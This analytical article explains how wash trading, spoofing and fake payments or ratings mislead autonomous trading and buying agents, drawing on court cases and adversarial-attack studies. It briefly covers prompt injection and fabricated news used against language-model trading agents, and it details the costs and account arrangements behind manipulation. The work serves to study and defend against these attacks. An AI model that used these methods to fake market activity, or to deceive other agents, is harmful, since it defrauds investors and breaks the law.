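# Fabricated market activity as an attack on autonomous agents

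## What agents read in market data, and what an attacker can change

Fabricated market activity is trading, bidding, paying or rating that someone stages to make others misjudge demand. Its best-known forms are wash trading, in which a trader in effect buys from himself, and spoofing, in which a trader places orders he means to cancel. Both can deceive people as well as autonomous agents, meaning software that reads data and acts on it (by trading, paying or picking a service) without a person approving each step.

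An autonomous agent in a market usually knows little about the company, token or shop it deals with. It relies on measurements, many of which record what other people appear to be doing, such as how much they trade or offer to trade, what they buy and what they endorse. These measurements are activity signals. Almost anyone with an account can add to them, so an outsider can change what the agent reads without altering its instructions or software.

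### The signals

Volume is the amount traded over a period. If 50,000 units of a token changed hands yesterday at about $10 each, the day's volume was 50,000 units, or $500,000. Traders commonly take high volume to show that many people want the asset and that a buyer will have no trouble selling it again. The inference about selling is weak, because volume counts past trades. What someone can trade now depends on the order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting to be filled, with their prices and sizes. For the same token it might look like this:

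| Buy orders | Sell orders |
|---|---|
| 200 units at $9.98 | 100 units at $10.02 |
| 300 units at $9.95 | 400 units at $10.05 |
| 500 units at $9.90 | 500 units at $10.10 |

The bid-ask spread is the gap between the highest buy price and the lowest sell price, here four cents, or 0.4% of the $10.00 midpoint. A narrow spread normally means a small trade is cheap. Depth is the quantity available to trade within a stated distance of the current price, here 500 units on each side within 0.5% and 1,000 within 1%. It indicates how large a trade the market can absorb. An agent that buys 600 units at once takes 100 at $10.02, 400 at $10.05 and 100 at $10.10, paying a little over $10.05 on average.

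The US regulator of futures and swaps, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), defines a liquid market in its *Futures Glossary* as one where people can buy and sell "with minimal effect on price". The definition doesn't mention volume. The glossary also describes post-trade transparency, which concerns recent trades, separately from pre-trade transparency, which concerns bids, offers and the quantities available. Volume comes from the trade tape, the public record of executed trades, which gives time, price and size but usually no names. Spread and depth come from the order book.

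Suppose now that someone with two accounts trades 100 units back and forth between them a thousand times in a day, at $10.00. Volume triples, from 50,000 units to 150,000. The wash share, which is the fraction of volume that comes from wash trades, is two thirds. The order book is unchanged and the buyer of 600 units still pays over $10.05, but an agent that uses volume as a stand-in for liquidity has tripled its estimate of liquidity.

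Analysts read a high count of traders as a sign of broad interest. The count offers some protection against wash trading, since a thousand trades between two accounts add only two traders to the total. But a wash trader can spread the same trades over 200 accounts, so that each takes part in only ten. Accounts that one party controls but presents as independent are called Sybil accounts.

Outside trading, the corresponding signals are payment counts and ratings. An agent that needs weather forecasts may have to choose between a paid service with 20,000 payments this month and another with 300. The higher count normally suggests satisfied customers, because people seldom keep paying for something useless. But the count does not show who paid, so a seller with 300 real payments can reach 20,000 by paying itself 19,700 times. Fake ratings shift an average more when a product has few real ones.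 Forty fake five-star ratings would raise an average of 4.0 to 4.8 for a product with ten ratings, but only to 4.04 for a product with a thousand. A customer's instructions can also make a rating a condition of purchase. When Robinhood, a US retail broker, launched a credit card for agents, its announcement gave the example of a customer telling an agent to buy a "5-star rated, durable dog toy" for at most $30 (Robinhood, 2026).

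### The agents and where they operate

The simplest agent is a fixed-rule bot, which follows conditions a person wrote in advance. A complete rule might be "Buy when daily volume reaches three times its monthly average." If the monthly average were 50,000 units, the wash trader with two accounts would have triggered it. An attacker who guesses the threshold knows how much volume to fabricate.

Developers fit a trained model to past data, such as a year of order books and the price changes that followed, instead of writing a threshold for it. The fitting determines how much weight each input gets. If large buy orders tended to come before price rises that year, the model will predict a rise when large buy orders appear, whoever placed them.

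A language-model agent takes in numbers and text together, under instructions in ordinary language. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, write it as a function:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

Here m is a snapshot of the market, containing prices, volume and technical indicators, and x is text such as news, social media posts and analysts' comments. The output is an action α (buy, sell or hold), a quantity q, and two prices at which to close the position, one to take a profit (tp) and one to limit a loss (sl). Such an agent takes little effort to build. Theirs is 130 lines of Python around a single call to one of OpenAI's smaller models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) surveys 15 academic schemes and describes other designs that divide the work among analyst, researcher, manager and trader agents, which process the data jointly before the system places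 a trade.

The three types can be combined. A customer can have a language model devise a rule and then leave the rule running. Retail customers have been able to do roughly this at Robinhood since 27 May 2026, when the broker began letting them connect outside AI agents to a dedicated trading account. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications call tools on other firms' systems. One suggested use was to test a strategy on past prices and then deploy it to buy "oversold" stocks automatically and sell them once they returned to their average price. Robinhood told customers that it does not supervise, monitor or audit these outside agents.

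On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app. It reported that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts since May and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day, a figure that includes all tool use, not only trades. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), the built-in agents were for millions of users, who could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. A month later the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on an earnings call that agentic accounts held more than $250 million of customers' assets (金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026, a Chinese transcript). That is less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform, or roughly $1,700 per account across 150,000 accounts. Sums of this size matter little in the shares of a large company, but they could matter a good deal in a thinly traded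 asset, where a few hundred units move the price.

These figures measure access to trading agents better than they measure the agents' autonomy. In Robinhood's built-in version, customers approve each trade unless they turn that setting off, and Robinhood has not published how many do. Interactive Brokers (2026) opened its accounts to nearly any AI tool in July, but the AI only drafts an instruction, which the client converts into an order. Wang and Saxena list both brokers as part of the same wave of agent trading, but the Interactive Brokers release does not meet the stricter definition of an agent. A false signal can still influence the draft that the client reads.

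Some of the subscriptions that Robinhood announced for its agents provide little besides activity data. They include an Unusual Whales feed that spots unusual options activity ($30 a month), a Nasdaq product that infers investors' sentiment and conviction from equity and options activity ($10), and a detector of "viral stocks" that tracks social chatter ($8).

### From market event to order

The thousand wash trades reach an agent in several steps. At the exchange, software matches each buy order with a sell order and records the trade. The exchange knows which accounts were on each side but publishes the trade on its tape without names. On a public blockchain, everyone can see the two wallet addresses, though not who owns them. An aggregator, a firm that collects data from many exchanges, adds up the trade sizes into a daily volume and may rank tokens by it. An interface then passes the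 result to the agent. Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes the broker's own server as giving AI platforms a defined set of tools and account actions. The agent decides and sends an order through a broker or wallet back to the exchange, where that order becomes data for other agents.

The data layer is everything between the market event and the agent. It reduces a thousand records with the same two accounts on them to one number, 150,000, which doesn't show which accounts were involved.

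An attacker can stage real trades or orders in the market itself. This is fabricated market activity, and the equivalent for payments and ratings is real payments and reviews from contrived customers. An attacker can instead falsify data in transit, for example by breaking into a feed and changing a figure from 50,000 to 150,000 when no additional trades took place. An exchange that reports invented trades does much the same thing at the source. Against a language-model agent, an attacker can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as a token's description, hoping the model will follow them.

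Wang and Saxena similarly distinguish attacks on an agent's instructions from attacks on the evidence it trusts. In their tests on stock-trading agents, fabricated news changed decisions 62% of the time, compared with 14% for prompt injection. They attribute the difference to the agent's policy of treating news as evidence and acting on it, which means the agent can act on an attacker's plausible fake "without breaking any of its own rules".

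The same reasoning applies to a contrived trade, and in one respect more strongly. A fake headline is false, so other outlets will fail to confirm it, and a check on its provenance (verifiable information about where data came from and whether anyone altered it) may expose it. A wash trade is misleading, but it really took place. The exchange matched it, the tape shows the correct time, price and size, and every honest aggregator will report the same figure. None of the 15 schemes in Wang and Saxena's survey combines a provenance check with a comparison across sources. That is a serious gap for news, but filling it would not stop a wash trade, because the trade would pass both checks.

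Wang and Saxena left spoofing out of their experiments because, they said, such attacks "target exchange mechanics instead of the agent's reasoning". Leaving it out is sensible for a study whose attacker has no capital and can only post text, but the distinction does not hold for agents in general. If an agent reads order-book depth to judge demand, a false order affects its reasoning as directly as a false headline does.

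### Wash trading and spoofing in law

In the CFTC's glossary, a wash trader makes, or pretends to make, trades that look like ordinary buying and selling "without incurring market risk or changing the trader's market position". The glossary carries a notice that its definitions do not express the Commission's legal views, but the Commodity Exchange Act prohibits the practice. Exchanges have more detailed tests. CME Group's *Wash Trades*, a lesson for users of its futures exchanges, sets out a test that requires both a result and an intent. The result is a purchase and sale of the same instrument, at the same or a similar price, for accounts with the same or common beneficial ownership. As evidence of intent, CME Group accepts prearrangement, or trades structured in a way that the parties should reasonably have known would produce a wash. A firm that trades with itself only to move a position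 between accounts, or to correct an error, still breaks the rule.

Wash trades can distort prices as well as volume, and the definition in *Preventing Market Abuse*, an educational handout from Futures Fundamentals, covers both. In the token's order book, two colluding accounts can trade at $9.99, $10.00 or $10.01 without matching anyone else's order, so they can choose which of those prices an agent reads as the last price.

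Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a trader spoofs by placing an order that he already means to cancel before anyone fills it. The CFTC's (2013) guidance on disruptive trading contrasts this provision, which requires intent, with the ban on trading at worse than the best available price, which a person can violate unintentionally. One of the guidance's examples of spoofing is using multiple bids or offers to create a false appearance of depth. Under Rule 575 of CME Group (2026), the trader must have intended to cancel the order, or to avoid execution, when he entered it, so someone who enters an order in good faith and later changes his mind has not spoofed.

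Suppose the 400 units on sale at $10.05 belong to a spoofer. He adds an order to buy 5,000 units at $9.92. Buy-side depth within 1% of the midpoint rises from 1,000 units to 6,000, and buy orders now make up 86% of all depth in that range, up from half. An agent that reads this as demand buys 600 units, including the spoofer's 400. He then cancels the large order, which never appears on the trade tape. The order was real while it stood, and a seller could have filled it, but only after selling 500 units to other people who were bidding higher prices.

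The tape and the public order book do not show intent or ownership. An agent therefore cannot apply the legal tests to what it reads; it can at most look for patterns that make a wash trade or a spoof likely. Intent hardly matters for the agent's purposes, because a trade between accounts of one owner, or of colluding owners, that adds volume without a real change of position misstates demand by the same amount whatever the motive. Researchers use "wash trade" in this wider sense when they estimate a wash share from data.

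### What the attacker wants

A spoofer wants to sell to the agent at a higher price than he would otherwise get. A token's creator may have the same aim on a larger scale, and use wash trades to make the token look busy until agents buy the creator's holdings. Other attackers want control of the agent's money. An agent looking for a fund, a trading pool or a successful trader to follow may deposit money where activity seems highest. A seller of data or consumer goods fakes payments or ratings to win the agent's business.

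An attacker can also target a ranking. If an aggregator lists tokens by daily volume, the wash trader's 150,000 units may place his token above one with 100,000 units of real trading. Agents that consider only the top of the list will then find his token and never examine the other. Whether such manipulation is worthwhile depends on the cost to fake, which is what an attacker must spend or risk to produce a given amount of a signal. For volume, this cost is mainly trading fees, plus the risk of interception, in which an outsider fills an order that the wash trader meant for his own second account.

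## How fake trading volume is made and what it costs

### Forms of wash trading

A wash trader wants to buy and sell without giving anything up, so that he can do it again. The table shows several ways to arrange the trades, where "A → B" means that account A sells to account B.

| Form | Trades in one cycle | What a record of the accounts would show |
|---|---|---|
| One account | A → A | The same account on both sides |
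| Pair | A → B, B → A | Two accounts trading back and forth |
| Triangle | A → B, B → C, C → A | No pair trades in both directions, but the asset returns to A |
| Chain | A → B, B → C, C → D | No loop among the trades; D sends the asset back to A outside the market |
| Cluster | Changing pairs among many accounts | Few repeated pairs; purchases and sales balance only across the group |

All five forms look alike on a trade tape without names. The more elaborate ones are meant to fool people who can see the accounts, such as an exchange's staff or anyone who reads a public blockchain. An exchange can easily reject an order that would fill another order from the same account. A cluster of accounts that trade with each other is harder to stop, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. Twenty accounts make 190 pairs and 200 make 19,900, enough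 for a thousand trades a day for 19 days without repeating a pair. Researchers have identified such wallet clusters on Polymarket, a prediction market.

Many small tokens trade on decentralized exchanges such as Uniswap, where a trader usually swaps with a liquidity pool instead of matching someone else's order. The pool holds two assets, such as a token and ether, and their ratio sets the price. Colluding wallets trade through the pool rather than directly with each other, with one buying tokens and another selling the same amount back.

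### Using the same money many times

In the earlier example, a wash trader's two accounts trade 100 units back and forth at $10.00 per unit. One account starts with the units and the other with $1,000. The first trade swaps their holdings, and the new owner can then sell the units back for the same $1,000. A thousand trades produce $1 million of volume from assets worth $2,000, which the wash trader still owns afterward.

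Ng's *Outsourced Cryptocurrency Wash Trading* gives the limit as A ≤ τq, where A is the back-and-forth volume, τ is the volume each unit of inventory can support during the job, and q is the inventory in active use. In the example, A is 100,000 and q is 100 units, so τ must be at least 1,000. A wash trader who uses software to place the orders can reach that number in a day with very little capital.

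### The cost formula

The cost of fake volume is roughly

C = V(f − r) + I + F

where V is the fake volume in dollars, f is the fee per dollar of volume (adding both sides of a trade if both pay), r is any rebate or reward per dollar, I is the expected loss from interception, and F is the fee of a hired firm, if there is one. The capital itself is not in the formula because the wash trader keeps it, though he loses money if the token's price falls while he holds it.

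If the exchange charges each side 0.1%, fees on $1 million of daily volume are $2,000. The wash trader loses much less to outsiders who intercept his trades. When his first account offers 100 units at $10.00, the order waits briefly between the best outside buy order, at $9.98, and the best outside sell order, at $10.02. If an outsider takes it first, he has to replace the 100 units at $10.02 each, which costs him $2. If that happens once in a hundred trades, or 10 times a day, he loses $20 a day. The whole operation then costs $2,020 a day, about 0.2% of the volume.

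Nearly all of that cost is the exchange's fee, so it falls to $20 on an exchange that charges no fee. Exchanges also often give discounts or payments to market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell, so a wash trader who qualifies as one pays less than an ordinary customer.

Faking volume can have a negative cost on platforms that give customers tokens in proportion to how much they trade. If the tokens are worth 0.3% of volume and fees are 0.2%, the wash trader in the example earns about $980 a day after interception losses, even if nobody is deceived. If the platform instead divides a fixed $10,000 a day among its traders, the reward per dollar traded falls as volume grows. Wash traders can then profit from adding volume until the total reaches about $5 million a day, when the reward only covers the fees.

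Suppose a pool holds 10,000 tokens and $100,000, and the product of the two balances must stay constant apart from fees. A wash trader uses one wallet to buy 99.01 tokens for $1,000, then sells them back for $1,000 from another. This adds $2,000 of volume and, at a fee of 0.3%, costs about $6. Trading fees go to whoever supplied the pool's assets, so a trader who owns the whole pool keeps the $6 and spends only the blockchain's transaction fees. *Demystifying Solana Bots* (Zheng, Lo and colleagues, 2026) gives the base charge on Solana, a low-fee blockchain, as 0.000005 SOL per signature. A thousand one-signature transactions would cost 0.005 SOL, or 50 cents if a SOL were worth $100.

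In a pool, an outsider can intercept the money by selling just after the first wallet's purchase has raised the price slightly. If he sells 99.01 tokens at that point, he gets the $1,000, and the wash trader's second wallet receives only about $980. Zheng and colleagues explain that on blockchains where pending transactions are public, traders scan the queue for transactions that will move the price and place their own accordingly.

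A token's creator who made the tokens for nothing may welcome an outsider who intercepts a trade by buying them, because the outsider pays him real money. He loses money when an outsider intercepts a trade by selling tokens to him.

*Data Reveals Wash Trading on Crypto Markets* (2024), by the market data company Kaiko, describes issuers who owned both the token and the pool. They put the full supply of a new token into a Uniswap pool with some ether and wash traded it from several wallets. After an average of ten days, they withdrew everything, including up to 22 times the ether they had put in. Kaiko attributes the extra ether to trading fees, but fees on an issuer's own wash trades only return his own money, so the profit must have come from outside buyers. Kaiko tracked four such tokens, which shows that the method works but not how common it is.

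### NexFundAI and CLS Global

In 2024 the FBI had a token called NexFundAI created, with a website that presented it as a way to invest in young AI companies, as bait for firms that sell fake volume. One of these firms was CLS Global, a self-described market maker registered in the United Arab Emirates with over 50 employees.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLS Global FZC LLC Plea Agreement* (2025), the firm admitted that its employee had told the supposed promoters on video calls that its algorithm made "self-trades" from multiple wallets, so that "it looks like organic buying and selling that is happening". The employee added, "I know that it's wash trading". CLS Global offered customers a dashboard that separated its own volume from everyone else's, so they could see the wash share while outsiders saw only the total.

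In its *Complaint* (2024), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that CLS Global charged $4,000 a month, payable in Tether, a token designed to be worth a dollar. According to the plea agreement, its "cheapest" plan was to use 30 wallets to produce $32,000 of volume a day for 31 days. The fee was therefore about 0.4% of the planned $992,000 in volume.

Trading ran from 23 August to 18 September 2024. The 30 wallets made 740 swaps, 374 purchases and 366 sales, totaling nearly $595,000. This was 98% of the token's volume in the period. The daily average was about $22,000, well short of the plan, and one month's fee was 0.7% of the volume produced.

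Besides the service fee, each swap incurred a pool fee and a payment to the Ethereum network, known as gas. The SEC gives no total for these, but if the pool charged 0.3% and gas averaged $5 a swap, they would have come to about $5,500, bringing the full cost to about 1.6% of volume. The CLS Global employee had quoted a far higher figure, $30,000 in fees for $200,000 of volume, or 15%. That estimate may have been a sales pitch, because the employee was urging the promoters to spend the $30,000 on getting the token listed at other exchanges, where "You can generate any number with zero fees".

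The token's code took at least 3% of each transaction: 1% for an investment fund, 1% for existing holders and 1% to destroy tokens. CLS Global asked the promoters to exempt its wallets. On $595,000 of trading, a 3% charge would have been nearly $18,000, more than the service fee. Because an issuer controls such charges, he can impose them on real buyers and exempt his own wash trader.

Outsiders made only 87 trades, worth about $10,000. According to the SEC, some people other than CLS Global appear to have bought the token, but nothing shows that the fake volume attracted them. NexFundAI is therefore good evidence of what fake volume costs, but not of how well it works.

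### HYDRO, where the hired firm also sold tokens

HYDRO was the token of Hydrogen Technology, a financial software company that was running out of cash in 2018. The SEC (2022) alleged that its chief executive, Michael Kane, sold 472 million of the company's tokens between May and October that year and that he found the sales pushed the price down. Hydrogen then hired Moonwalkers, a South African firm, for $9,000 a month to create the appearance of active trading and to sell the company's tokens while lowering the price as little as possible. Kane set a target of 200 to 400 million tokens a month, or 1.8% to 3.6% of the total supply.

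Ng models the difference between the two jobs. If the hired firm buys B tokens and sells S, its total activity is V = B + S and its net selling is L = S − B. Its cost is

C = ½c<sub>V</sub>V² + ½c<sub>L</sub>L²

The first term is the cost of trading back and forth. The second is the additional cost of net selling, which arises because outsiders have to buy the tokens and the price falls as they do. The firm chooses the cheapest combination of purchases and sales that meets its target for total activity and any sales quota it has.

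Suppose the activity target is 1,000 tokens and c<sub>L</sub> is four times c<sub>V</sub>. Ng's solution then gives:

| Sales quota | Tokens bought | Tokens sold | Net selling | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or less | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 600 | 400 | 600 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,600 |

A firm with a low sales quota, or none, buys back everything it sells. With a quota of 600, it replaces some purchases with sales. With a quota above 625, more net selling is so costly that the firm adds purchases as well as sales, and net selling stays at a quarter of its activity. This fraction is smaller when trading back and forth is cheaper. An issuer who wants cash should therefore set a quota for net sales, since a firm can meet a quota for gross sales largely by trading back and forth.

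Ng used blockchain data to reconstruct the 30 wallets' trades in NexFundAI. The wallets bought 469.2 billion tokens and sold 469.8 billion, so net selling was 0.07% of activity. In HYDRO, the company's accounts bought 3.14 billion tokens and sold 3.62 billion, so net selling was 7.06% of activity, about 104 times the share for CLS Global in NexFundAI.

The CLS Global trades also show wallets acting as a cluster. Within a single day, the cluster's purchases and sales cancelled out for 97.6% of activity on average. The imbalances of individual wallets amounted to 20% of activity, but almost all of that imbalance disappeared when Ng added the 30 wallets together. Within 24 hours, the cluster bought back 98.9% of the tokens it sold, while the wallet that made the sale bought back only 16.9%. Someone who examined the wallets one at a time would have seen what looked like many buyers and sellers.

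Two cases are not enough to show that the sales instruction caused the difference, especially since CLS Global traded against a pool for four weeks while Moonwalkers worked on order-book exchanges for about six months. The HYDRO totals come from a defence expert's declaration about company accounts, which does not include the individual trades.

HYDRO also fits the model only loosely. Kane's target works out at 1.2 to 2.4 billion tokens over six months. If he meant gross sales, as in the model, the accounts far exceeded the target, and it gave them no reason to sell more than they bought. If he meant net sales, they fell far short, at 0.48 billion. Ng notes that the instruction is ambiguous. Tyler Ostern, who ran Moonwalkers, seems to have cared about net sales. He told Kane that when outside sellers intercepted the bot's buy orders and filled part of them, the bot cancelled the rest, so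 that "we're not buying back all the tokens we just sold".

An agent that looks only at volume cannot tell the two cases apart, even though the difference affects its money. When an issuer sells more tokens than it buys, outside buyers end up with the extra tokens, and the agent may be one of those buyers.

### Why people want fake volume

The simplest motive for faking volume is to attract buyers. CLS Global's employee spoke of creating FOMO, the fear of missing out, and suggested adding the extra volume just before the promoters' announcements. Ostern told Kane that there would be chances to raise the price and sell to "the FOMO guys".

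A high ranking helps a token reach those buyers. Ostern promised to try to keep HYDRO near the top of CoinMarketCap, a site that ranked tokens by trading volume. Later in October 2018 he reported that the token was first by volume on a US exchange, that around half of the volume was fake, and that the bot had generated roughly a million in about three seconds. Kane replied that high volume "helps to attract other exchanges", one or two of which were getting in touch each week.

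Exchanges create some of this demand by requiring a minimum volume before they list a token or keep it listed. Ng's inventory of cases includes a June 2024 agreement in which Gotbit, another self-described market maker, promised to meet the exchanges' minimums for a token called Robo Inu. It would receive no fee for any month in which it failed. The minimums are presumably meant to keep out inactive tokens, but they gave the issuer a reason to pay for wash trades. Exchanges can also gain when their own volume is inflated. Ng cites research by Amiram and colleagues, who found more inflated volume where exchanges faced more competition, and found that the exchanges benefited in the short term but later suffered damage to their reputations.

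The service fee can be a very small share of volume for a larger customer. Gotbit had earlier charged about $3,000 to $6,000 a month for Robo Inu and recommended starting at $200,000 of volume a day. At that volume, the fee is 0.05% to 0.1%, compared with 0.4% in CLS Global's plan for NexFundAI.

### Public bot code

An attacker can fake trading volume with software instead of hiring people, and some of that software is public. Zheng and colleagues collected 586 GitHub repositories of Solana bot code. They used a language model to summarize the functions in each one, then sorted the repositories by main purpose. Wash trading was the main purpose of 21, or 3.6%. Two of the researchers checked 100 repositories by hand and confirmed the main category of 91, so the count is approximate.

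The wash-trading bots were among the simpler ones, averaging 17 distinct building blocks, such as fetching a price or submitting a transaction. Arbitrage bots, which look for price differences between markets, averaged 48. The wash-trading bots also shared more parts with one another than some other types did. The study does not show how much anyone uses this code, because its blockchain data came from services for ordinary trading and arbitrage and contained no market-manipulation bots.

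### Penalties

The formula leaves out the risk of punishment. CLS Global pleaded guilty to wire fraud and conspiracy, and in April 2025 a federal court in Boston ordered it to pay $428,059 and barred it from US cryptocurrency markets during three years of probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*. A civil judgment the same month, described in the SEC's *CLS Global FZC LLC* (2025), included a $425,000 penalty, but the firm can count its criminal payment towards that.

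According to the plea agreement, CLS Global gained about $3,000 from the job. A 0.7% chance of such a penalty would have wiped out the expected profit. But the firm advertised more than 500 active clients, and if that were true and each paid $4,000 a month, the penalty would equal about a week's revenue. Losing American clients may have hurt the firm more than the penalty did.

The people behind HYDRO went to prison. *Two Men Sentenced for Orchestrating Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Securities Fraud and Wire Fraud* (U.S. Department of Justice, June 2024) reports terms of three years and nine months for Kane and two years and eleven months for Shane Hampton, Hydrogen's head of financial engineering. Ostern received two years. The conspirators made about $7 million of wash trades, placed over $300 million of spoof orders, and earned about $2 million from selling HYDRO. Gotbit's founder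 pleaded guilty in March 2025 and was sentenced to eight months.

Suspicions of wash trading have continued in 2026, including on a regulated US exchange. In September, CoinGeek's *Prediction markets behaving badly, but will regulators act?* (2026) reported allegations of unusually high volume at Kalshi, a prediction market, in ether perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of ether and never expire. Kalshi denied that the CFTC was investigating wash trades in these contracts.

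## False liquidity: orders that mislead trading models

Wash trading inflates volume, while spoofing distorts the order book. A spoof's effect on an agent's decision depends on how the agent uses the order book to make its forecast.

### From order book to forecast

The simplest method uses order-book imbalance. If B is the quantity people are bidding for and A is the quantity they are offering to sell, then

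I = (B − A) / (B + A)

Imbalance runs from −1, when all the waiting orders are to sell, to +1, when all are to buy. If there are bids for 400 shares and offers of 600, imbalance is (400 − 600)/1,000 = −0.2, which suggests that the price is more likely to fall. If a spoofer then adds bids for 800 shares, imbalance becomes (1,200 − 600)/1,800 ≈ +0.33, and the forecast switches from a fall to a rise although nobody has traded.

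Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, measured how well this signal works, using a year of data on ten Nasdaq stocks. They counted only orders at the best buy and sell prices and fitted a logistic regression, which converts imbalance into a probability that the next price move is upward:

P(up) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a + bI)</sup>)

The regression estimates a and b from past data. If a were 0 and b were 2, the 800 fake shares would raise the probability from 40% to 66%. For stocks priced below $50, the regression predicted the direction of the next move about 50–60% better than a model that ignored imbalance. For stocks above $100, it did 10–30% better. This improvement gives agents good reason to use imbalance, so spoofers have good reason to fake it.

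Newer models read the individual messages that add, cancel and fill orders. In *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (2026), Linna, Baltakys and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on recent messages for seven Nasdaq stocks. It uses the last 512 messages to predict whether the average price over the next 100 messages will be higher, lower or about the same. The researchers then appended artificial messages to almost 500,000 real sequences. New buy orders pushed the forecast up and new sell orders pushed it down, and larger orders generally moved it more. The forecast hardly changed when they added an order and then deleted it.

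This suggests a spoofer has to get the agent to act while the fake order is still standing. But each test added only one order of ordinary size, so the result may not hold for a large or repeated spoof.

A model can also produce valid order messages without keeping track of the order book. In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, Chen and Glasserman (2026) trained a language model on synthetic order-book data. It produced almost perfectly valid sequences of events but failed to learn the state of the book those events create.

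### Attacks on forecasting models

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) is an early demonstration of this attack on machine-learning models. The study used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Its models took in one minute of the size-weighted average price of orders at the ten best prices on each side of the book, and predicted whether that average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

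The attacker could add orders for whole shares at any of those prices, worth up to $100,000 in total. He chose the orders by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that most increased the model's error. For comparison, the researchers also added random orders worth over $2 million.

| Stock and model | Correct on normal data | Correct with random orders | Correct under attack | Average capital in a successful attack |
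|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, layered network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, recurrent network | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, layered network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

The attack overturned 80% of the layered network's correct predictions for Ford with orders that made up about 0.4% of the shares on the book. Nvidia was harder to attack because it traded less and cost about $180 a share, compared with $9 for Ford. The attacker could not make small enough adjustments with whole shares.

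This attacker knew the model's parameters and could see the whole minute of data in advance, which no real trader can. Goldblum and colleagues therefore prepared fixed sequences of orders that an attacker could place without knowing the future, and tested them on models they had not used to design them. A sequence designed against the layered network made it switch to the attacker's chosen forecast in 36% of the Ford cases it had otherwise got right. The same sequence worked on the recurrent network in 40% of cases, but on the linear model in only 12%. The fake orders were about 1% of the order book. An attacker may be able to train their own model and use it to design orders that fool someone else's.

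The experiment's main weakness is that it used recorded market data, so other traders could not respond to the fake orders by changing their own or trading against them. The attacks cost less than $1 on average, before fees, assuming that an attack order would fill when a recorded trade took place at its price. The researchers did not test whether the attacker could profit. The models were also only one to four percentage points better than a random guess, and forecasts based on such weak evidence may be unusually easy to overturn.

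Miot's *Adversarial trading* (2021) simulates a simple market in which the other traders respond to the attacker's orders. The market has 40 investors and a market maker that raises its prices when buy orders outweigh sell orders and lowers them when they don't. Small orders chosen to mislead a forecasting model reduced the market maker's average profit to 67% of normal. Random small orders reduced it to 71%, so careful design added little. The attacker lost money, and the ordinary investors did better than before.

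### Size, distance and the risk of a fill

A spoofer's main constraint is that someone may fill the fake order. He can reduce this risk by placing the order further from the current price, but it may then affect forecasts less. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) studies this trade-off in bitcoin and ether trading on Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange.

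Their model gives each recent order a weight of

v × e<sup>−βt</sup> × e<sup>−ηδ</sup>

where v is the order's size in dollars, t is its age in seconds and δ is its distance from the midpoint in basis points (hundredths of a percent). The constants β and η set how fast the weight falls with age and distance. With η = 1, a new order two basis points away counts for 14% of its size. With η = 0.1, it counts for 82%. The researchers added up the weights on each side of the book for three values of β and four of η. Together with six measures of recent trades and the bid-ask spread, this made 31 inputs to a small neural network, which predicted the distribution of price changes over the next second.

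They then inserted hypothetical orders. Larger orders and those closer to the best price changed the forecast more. The effect was strongest for orders of at least $50,000 within a few basis points of the best price, but orders did not have to be at that price to have an effect. Bitcoin orders also changed the forecast for ether, so a spoofer can place a fake order in one market and trade in another. The researchers averaged only ten moments for each combination of size and distance, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

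To find out when spoofing would be profitable, Fabre and Challet imagined a trader who offers $100 of bitcoin at the best sell price and places a large fake bid to attract buyers. If his offer doesn't fill within a second, he sells immediately and pays a 0.05% fee, or five cents. If somebody fills a fake bid of $4,500, he has to sell the bitcoin he bought, which costs him $2.25 in fees plus any loss from a fall in the price. Counting only fees, one unwanted fill cancels the savings from 45 successes.

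The researchers compared a trader's expected costs with and without a fake bid, then applied the same test to real orders from 4 to 7 December 2024. Of 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500, 31% could have made spoofing profitable. The test does not check whether the trader cancelled the order or had a genuine one on the other side, so the 31% is not an estimate of how many were spoofs. None of the large orders it flagged was at the best price, so an agent that measures imbalance only at the best prices would have ignored them, while one that adds up several price levels would have counted them.

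The check took less than 100 microseconds per order, fast enough for an exchange or agent to run it as orders arrive. Its accuracy is unknown because the data did not identify traders and the researchers had no confirmed spoofs to test it against.

### Spoofing and ordinary cancellation

Honest traders cancel orders all the time. A market maker replaces its quotes whenever the price moves. The futures trader Michael Coscia was the first person criminally convicted of spoofing in the US, and his defence pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. According to Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader*, Coscia's program cancelled its large orders after a few milliseconds, or sooner if one of them or the small order on the other side filled. This gave other traders little time to fill the fake orders.

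An appeals court upheld Coscia's conviction in 2017. Much of the evidence of intent was statistical. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* reports that only 0.08% of his large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange filled, compared with 35.61% of his small ones. That contrast is stronger evidence of intent than a high cancellation rate, but an investigator can see it only by knowing which orders came from the same trader, and an agent that reads a public order book usually doesn't have that information.

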